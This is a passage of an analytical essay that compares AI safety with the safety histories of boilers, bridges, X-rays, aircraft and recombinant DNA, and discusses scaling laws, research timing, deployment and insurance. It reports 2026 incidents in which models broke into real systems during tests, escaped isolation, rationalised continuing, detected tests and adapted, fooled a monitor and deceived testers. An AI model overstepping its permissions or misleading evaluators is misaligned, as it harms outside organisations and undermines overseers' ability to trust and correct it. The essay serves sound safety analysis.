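The older cases support part of this. Protective practices mostly came after failures, and bridge designers repeatedly met unexpected problems when they built larger versions of designs that had worked. But no boiler or bridge could have killed everyone, so these cases are no evidence that the first serious AI failure would. That depends on how capable AI systems become, what goals they have, and whether weaker systems first fail in similar ways that people can learn from.

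Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world but took decades to spread. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be slowest to adopt AI where mistakes are most dangerous. They also argue that safety depends on how people use a model, so developers cannot ensure it through the model alone. They cite software for detecting sepsis that did well in its maker's checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

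Slow adoption gives people time to learn, but some dangerous technologies have spread quickly. Doctors around the world took up X-rays within months, and American yards built 2,699 Liberty ships in four years. Slower adoption would also have done little to prevent the X-ray cancers that took thirty years to kill. The AI incidents of 2026 described below happened during testing, before any customer had adopted the model.

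### What developers can predict

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called *parameters*. Developers first train it to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its *loss* measures how poorly it predicts on average. The loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters and text, following a *scaling law*, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, write in this form:

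loss = floor + a / parameters^b + c / tokens^d

The floor is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Researchers find the constants by training small models. With plausible values (a floor of 1.7, a = 400, b = 0.34, c = 410 and d = 0.28), a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text has a loss of about 2.58. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as much computing and lowers the loss to 2.14. The smaller model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 8 per cent, and the larger one about 12 per cent. A developer can calculate these figures before paying for the larger model, much as an engineer can use Wöhler's results to estimate the life of an axle that hasn't been made yet.

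The law is easy to miss or get wrong. Lourie and colleagues fitted it to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. They found no law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 to find an accurate one. The two best-known early studies differed on how to divide a budget between parameters and text, and developers who followed the first trained their models on too little text.

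Particular abilities are much harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found that performance on individual tasks closely followed a simple trend only 39 per cent of the time. Small changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. The paper trains a second neural network to predict a model's results. On 66 tasks, its predictions were 44 per cent better than those of a standard curve, but they don't explain why performance improves on some tasks and not on others.

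The loss is predictable partly because it is an average, and for the same reason developers can learn little from it about rare behaviour. If one token in 100,000 comes from a situation that matters for safety, and the model's loss there jumps from 2 to 10, the overall loss rises by only 0.00008. Models that learn from the same data and reach the same loss seem to have the same abilities, but a developer cannot use this to predict what those abilities will be. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and avoid harm, and the scaling law for the first stage does not cover the effects of this further training.

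No one can specify in advance which situations will differ too much from the training data for a model to be reliable. Nguyen gives the example of image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. In the terms used for the older technologies, developers have a theory of a model's average performance but not of its main ways of failing.

### Whether a theory is possible

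*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that nobody can construct a usable theory of a large neural network. Such a theory would depend on billions of numbers, and a tiny change in the input might completely change the output, so nobody could prove that the network behaves well across a range of inputs. Training the network further to improve its behaviour would only make the theory more complicated.

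Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is already emerging. They point out that researchers can record every parameter at every step of training, so the difficulty is complexity rather than lack of access. They hope to predict overall quantities, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

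They already have some successes. In the simplest kind of training, each step moves a parameter downhill on the loss by the slope times a chosen *learning rate*. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, with its lowest point at zero, then

new value = old value × (1 − learning rate × curvature)

When the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, the number in brackets falls below −1. Each step then overshoots the bottom by more than the last, much as each swing of a fluttering bridge is larger than the one before. In experiments, the curvature often climbs to about this limit and stays there. Researchers have shown that this happens because the overshooting pushes the network towards flatter parts of the loss, and their equations closely match the network's path.

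The older technologies count against the claim that a theory of AI is impossible, because engineers could study them without a complete description of how they worked. Wöhler predicted how long axles would last without knowing what happened inside the iron, and Scanlan measured the wind's forces on bridge decks without calculating the airflow. But they knew to measure stress and damping, and nobody has found an equivalent quantity that predicts when a model will deceive a user or exceed its instructions.

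Simon and colleagues concede that theory still plays little part in everyday AI development, and that nobody can explain why scaling laws have the exponents they do. They compare their own work on the theory of training to physics, the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a model's goals and behaviour to psychology. Of the three, they place the theory of training furthest from behaviour, where most of the feared failures would appear. It could therefore explain how AI works but do little to predict how it fails, as thermodynamics did for boilers.

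### The 2026 incidents

On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case and revised some of the company's July statements.

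The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected. That was an ordinary mistake, like the one behind the Boeing door plug, but the models' behaviour once they were connected was harder to explain.

In July Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, which the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning. To check this, its researchers restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. In the most serious case, stronger evidence that the systems were real made little difference until it was unmistakable. Fresh copies of the same model were much more likely to recognise individual pieces of the evidence as real when shown them without the rest of the task. Anthropic concluded that the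 model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and that the company should not have relied so heavily on the model's account.

The other models failed differently. One eventually identified its target as real and stopped, but it carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped only by chance. Another identified its target as a real company but wrongly treated it as covered by the test. It attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that it had no permission. Marten's records of boiler explosions also showed that what looked like one kind of accident had several causes.

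Anthropic had also tested the models before release and had not expected misbehaviour this severe. It had never given them an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. Downer describes this difficulty, in which testers reproduce only the conditions they have thought to include. But Anthropic had already reported milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness.

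In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Extra training on good behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Anthropic found no single root cause, so it has a protective practice that seems to help but no theory of why the behaviour arises. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure how they would act in a real system.

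Anthropic was investigating its own product, and it has asked METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to investigate separately. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions, pursue goals beyond the assigned task or co-operate with other copies of themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar incident in its tests. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

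### Five differences from the older technologies

An AI system connected to the internet can affect strangers anywhere. A boiler explosion killed people nearby, whereas the Claude models harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the test. But radioactive material from nuclear technology also reached people far away, at Rongelap and around Windscale. Isolation can limit the reach of an AI system, much as a filter limited the radioactive release from the Windscale fire. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated.

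This reply relies on isolating the system, so it does not address the case Yudkowsky and Soares fear, in which the system is capable enough to escape. The closest precedent is the worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could calculate how far a bomb was from doing so, but nobody has comparable equations for what an AI system will try to do.

**Whether people can see the harm.** X-ray workers could not feel the dose that would eventually kill them. An AI system can also do damage that nobody notices, and Anthropic did not discover a January 2026 incident until August. Many developers rely on a model's written reasoning to monitor it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance that models could do little to disguise this reasoning. But in December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming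 harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening.

AI developers, however, can keep records that early radiologists never had. A radiologist in 1910 could not measure the doses of 1896. After its first search missed the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases as serious. But the usefulness of records depends on the methods for searching them, and one of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the worst incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

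Unlike an axle in a testing machine, an AI model may behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A good result might then show only that the model recognised the test.

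Older tests also misled people, as when de Havilland tested a cabin that earlier overloads had strengthened. The remedy was to reproduce service conditions more faithfully. AI developers can do the same by using realistic data and tools and by watching models in actual use, but the remedy may not last as long. Once engineers knew to use a fresh cabin, the test stayed valid for later aircraft, because aluminium behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. A newer AI model may recognise an environment as a test when its predecessor did not, so developers have to check the test again for each new model.

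Language models have more varied uses than boilers did. A boiler had a working pressure, so an inspector could test it at 1.5 times that pressure. A language model may write software for one customer and answer medical questions for another, so no single number describes the demands on it. Narayanan and Kapoor propose judging safety separately for each use. For example, a hospital would test a diagnostic tool on its own patients.

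Steam, like AI, was a general technology. It drove mills, pumps, boats and locomotives, but the boilers all burst for similar reasons, so one boiler code could cover many of these uses. AI failures in different uses may also share causes. Anthropic saw biased reasoning both in its hacking tests and in a business exercise, where a model called price fixing unethical and then justified it. If such failures share a mechanism, one theory could cover many uses. Otherwise, each use will need its own tests, and developers will miss some.

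Shipyards built thousands of Liberty ships to one plan, but the steel and welds varied, and most of the ships never had a serious fracture. Copies of an AI model, however, are identical. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the AI attacked the same real company in four separate runs of the same test. Copying can also make backups useless. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now commonly use one language model to monitor another. If two independent monitors each miss 1 harmful action in 100, together they will miss about 1 in 10,000. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same actions, the second adds no protection.

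Identical copies also have advantages. A fault that researchers find in one copy of a model is present in all of them, whereas a proof test on one boiler revealed nothing about a bad plate in the next. Investigators can also rerun an AI accident many times, changing one detail at a time, which the engineers who studied the Comet could not do with the aircraft lost off Elba. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct or withdraw every copy at once, while railways had to replace weak axles one by one. A developer loses that ability once it publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, because it can't recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

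## When safety research should come relative to deployment

A technology that is becoming safer can still kill more people each year if its use grows quickly enough:

accidents per year = exposure × hazard rate

Exposure is the amount of use that can lead to harm, and the hazard rate is the number of accidents per unit of use. Accidents rise whenever exposure grows faster than the hazard rate falls. The figures in Langlois and colleagues imply that steamboat travel on the western rivers grew by nearly 15 per cent a year between 1825 and 1852, while explosions per mile travelled fell by about 8 per cent a year. The number of explosions therefore rose by about 5 per cent a year (1.147 × 0.918 = 1.053), from 4 to 16.

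The 8 per cent figure is sensitive to the choice of years, because a few more or fewer explosions change the rate a lot. Measured from 1829, a quiet year, the hazard rate fell by 3 per cent a year, and measured from 1830, the worst year, it fell by 11 per cent. A trend line through all 28 years gives a fall of about 7 per cent a year. In every version, travel grew faster than the hazard rate fell.

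Congress passed its two steamboat Acts 14 years apart. Steamboat travel grew 3.4-fold in between, which is less than two doublings. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025 and 800 million that October. If steamboat travel had doubled that quickly, legislators would have had about 14 months to pass the second Act before travel grew by the same amount.

Rapid growth also makes an early start on research more valuable. Suppose a technology causes 10 accidents in its first year, its use doubles every year, and researchers need four years to find a remedy. If they begin on the day of release, there will be 150 accidents (10 + 20 + 40 + 80) before they finish. If they begin a year earlier, there will be 70. At the steamboats' rate of growth, the same head start would cut the total only from about 50 to 35. This assumes researchers can tell in advance what to work on.

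### Why capability is not exposure

An AI model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long humans typically take, that the model completes half the time (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at METR, which introduced the measure, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models now reach 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour on the earlier set in March 2025.

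Putting 3.6 months into the exposure equation would be a mistake, because exposure depends on how much a model is used as well as on what it can do. The result would be to shrink the interval between the steamboat Acts to about six months. A model that can do a week's work creates no exposure if nobody uses it, while a much weaker one creates a lot if it answers millions of questions a day. Greater capability may raise exposure, because people give the model more work, and may lower the hazard rate if the model makes fewer mistakes. It may also make each accident worse, which the equation leaves out because it only counts accidents.

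The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and it is less clear how well they apply to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projections were 33 and 41 times too long.

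The faster AI models improve, the sooner a safety finding can become outdated. At METR's rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so researchers who spend a year studying one model may publish when much more capable models are in use.

### Starting early or waiting

In a 2014 essay, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should work on risks that could destroy humanity's future. His main reason for waiting was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Researchers who start too soon may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or struggle with problems that later tools would make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

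However, some research has to happen in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so hiring more people at the end cannot fully make up for a late start. Training researchers, raising money and correcting a mistaken research direction also bring benefits for longer if they happen early. Ord thought such work might be worth ten times as much in the early years, so he recommended doing more of it first and leaving most research on specific dangers until later.

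He wrote three years before Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, so anyone studying the failures of a particular design then would probably have picked the wrong one. That objection is much weaker now that the designs are in use, but it still applies to systems that work differently from current ones.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued for doing more of the specific research early because, if AI arrives soon, only the people already working on its dangers can help, whereas a later arrival would give many more people time to contribute. He also argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of solving it. One more researcher then adds ten times as much to that chance on a problem that will get 100 researchers as on one that will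 get 1,000.

He compared work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at its arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"):

value of soon work / value of later work = (chance of soon / chance of later) × (relevance of today's work if soon / if later) × (total work if later / total work if soon)

The median guesses of a few of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave a ratio of 3.3 (0.22 × 1.5 × 10), which favours preparing for an early arrival. The ratio ranges from about 0.1 with all the lowest guesses to about 150 with all the highest. A second model, in which work done today attracts more work later, gave 0.66, which slightly favours the later problem. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither kind of work was vastly better than the other, but that the models weakly supported doing more to prepare for an early arrival. Progress since 2015 has made an early arrival look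 much more likely than his colleagues thought, which raises the first term (0.22).

In the later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord still thinks that nobody can pin down when advanced AI will arrive, and he recommends a mixture of work suited to different arrival dates. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models how a funder should spread its money over time, and favours spending more now. Saving also carries the risk that the funder will collapse, as the FTX Foundation, one of the two funders the article describes as crucial, did in November 2022.

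The case for early research is strongest when people might not be able to recover from the first failure. Before testing the first atomic bomb, for example, physicists had to work out whether it could ignite the atmosphere. When failures are recoverable, waiting has an advantage, because using the technology reveals problems nobody would have thought to study.

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring technologies whose faults are quick to find and easy to correct, and avoiding dependence on the rest. The dilemma is less severe when experiments can reveal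 faults that would otherwise appear only in use. Wöhler, for example, could find out how many turns an iron bar would survive by testing bars, without relying on a national railway.

### When trial and error fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) observes that engineers usually succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. If that works for AI, he argues, humanity will probably survive anyway, so researchers who want to improve the odds should concentrate on the ways this process could fail.

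Fixing problems after deployment can fail because the problems become hidden. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. They soon write programs that fail silently. He thinks developers do something similar when they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, because this rewards mistakes that people do not notice. Problems can also be missed because nobody asks the right question. Someone might build a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly and never ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Feedback can also be too slow. A laboratory test of leaded petrol would have had to run for decades, on a large scale, to reveal the harm.

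The older technologies fit this account fairly well. Trial and error worked best on boilers, which failed quickly and obviously. It worked badly on X-rays because the harm appeared long after exposure, and on the Comet because de Havilland did not consider how its earlier strength tests had affected the cabin it later tested for fatigue.

Critics reply that trial and error is rarely all or nothing, and that researchers can often restate a problem to make part of it testable. They add that although developers may have only one chance with a system powerful enough to be catastrophic, they can still learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 reply to Wentworth, asks whether developers could start with a model that mostly accepts correction and carefully improve it until it accepts correction fully. The same reply says that trying this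 with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

Writers on AI safety also disagree about what to learn from the Wright brothers. In 1896 the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal lost control of his glider, fell and broke his neck. The Wrights decided to solve control before adding an engine. They flew gliders from the ground like kites, then rode them low over the sand at Kitty Hawk in North Carolina. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and took their own measurements. They first flew with an engine in December 1903. Samuel Langley had more money and put power before control, and his aircraft had crashed into the Potomac twice that autumn.

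Some credit the Wright brothers' success to trial and error, since they had no reliable theory and could not have mastered control without flying. Others answer that the Wrights did most of their learning on kites, gliders and model wings because experiments with a powered aircraft were so dangerous. The second reading is more useful to AI developers, who could look for similarly safer ways to learn, such as smaller models or isolated test environments. But the Wrights knew which danger they were trying to avoid, which AI developers may not, and a glider did not behave differently when it was being tested, as an AI model might. The Wrights' method also did not prevent every accident. Orville crashed during a demonstration in 1908, and his passenger died.

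### Research first

The nuclear chain reaction is the best historical support for doing safety research before a technology spreads. A more recent case shows that such caution can also have drawbacks. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

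In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and adding DNA from animal viruses. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for experiments that seemed riskier. The safeguards included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to live outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and began to relax them within three years, as evidence of safety built up. In one test, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus infected mice far less readily than the virus itself did.

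The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, and the rules that followed probably hindered research more. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site, and the attempt failed. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, later regretted signing it. No disaster followed when the rules were relaxed, so the precaution may have prevented nothing. But nobody could have known that in 1974, and the pause gave scientists time to plan safeguards while few laboratories were using the technique. The pause was also easy to reverse. Paul Berg, who led the call for it, later wrote that a similar agreement would be harder to reach in fields where companies do much of the research.

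In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for caution. One was a security breach involving its models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The other was early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later. Sam Altman, its chief executive, then talked to staff about a voluntary pause with rival companies, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult.

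### Iterative deployment

Mechanics made steamboats safer by a process close to releasing successive versions and correcting the faults found in use. Langlois and colleagues quote a historian who describes "plodding progress" by anonymous craftsmen, such as redesigning a boiler so that crews could clean it in three hours instead of six. Most western boats had the same basic engine, so an improvement to one could spread to the others. Passengers and crews were at risk while the mechanics learned.

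OpenAI has long called its approach "iterative deployment", and an episode in April 2025 shows it working. The company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively and endorse bad ideas. Tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Users complained, and within days the company began to withdraw the update. It later said that giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem.

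That partly supports Wentworth, because training on people's approval had made the model worse. But the fault was obvious, so people noticed it at once, and the company could withdraw every copy. If the update had instead made the model slightly worse at admitting uncertainty, users might have kept approving of it for months.

Developers can learn from a new model's use with less harm by limiting how many people use it at first, while the hazard rate is unknown. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access one customer at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). However, a small group of chosen customers may not encounter rare failures, or may use the model differently from everyone else.

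### Inspection and insurance

Inspectors for boiler insurers such as Hartford could find many faults by looking, so the insurers did not need to know exactly why boilers exploded. Explosions were also frequent enough to learn from, and one explosion did not make another more likely. Insured owners paid a premium and gave up some freedom, but they could keep running their boilers while engineers learned more about the explosions.

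Insurers of AI can't count on failures being independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a $1 million claim each year. If the failures are independent, it can expect about 10 claims a year and will hardly ever see more than 20. If every business uses the same model and they all fail together, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a single $10 billion bill about once in a thousand years, which few insurers could pay.

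Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, began offering clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general business policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, instead follows Hartford's model by auditing AI systems against its own standard and selling insurance for them. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a broader standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI but gives little evidence of how a particular model will behave. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, much as British boiler owners had to report explosions from 1882.

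Outside inspectors also need access and the freedom to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The agreement at least let METR disclose the removals. Readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust, and other inspectors can't learn from it as Marten wanted engineers to learn from records of boiler explosions.

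### Release conditional on tests

The steamboat Act of 1852 and the British rules that followed the Comet accidents both made passing a test a condition of service. Such a rule protects people only if passing the test predicts safety in service, and the Comet had passed every test required of it. These rules also delay deployment and sometimes keep out a product that would have been safe.

AI developers have mostly written such rules for themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework in 2023 or 2024 that names dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards a model needs if it has them. Companies can also change the rules they write. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting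 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was revising the framework after Astra came close to the critical threshold for hacking. Constantin also put the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing power, so safeguards use substantial computing power even when a model passes.

Developers sometimes hold a model back. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what testers asked without checking with them. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against its unauthorised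 behaviour. The model was expected to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), and OpenAI gave up that improvement. The delay was short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The decision shows that testing can stop the release of a commercially attractive product, though the tests might still miss a model that deceived people more skilfully. A test before public release can also come too late, since the hacking incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still testing their models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, accordingly describes safeguards that start earlier. The company isolates models during research, tests and closely monitors those its own staff use, and then adds further protections for public release.

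A company that waits for safety tests before deploying may lose customers to one that does not. Steamboat owners may have faced the same problem. Langlois and colleagues suggest that owners wanted the government to license engineers partly because a common rule would stop competitors from hiring cheap, unqualified ones. OpenAI now makes a similar argument, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It proposes requiring all leading developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they build models beyond agreed levels of ability. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.
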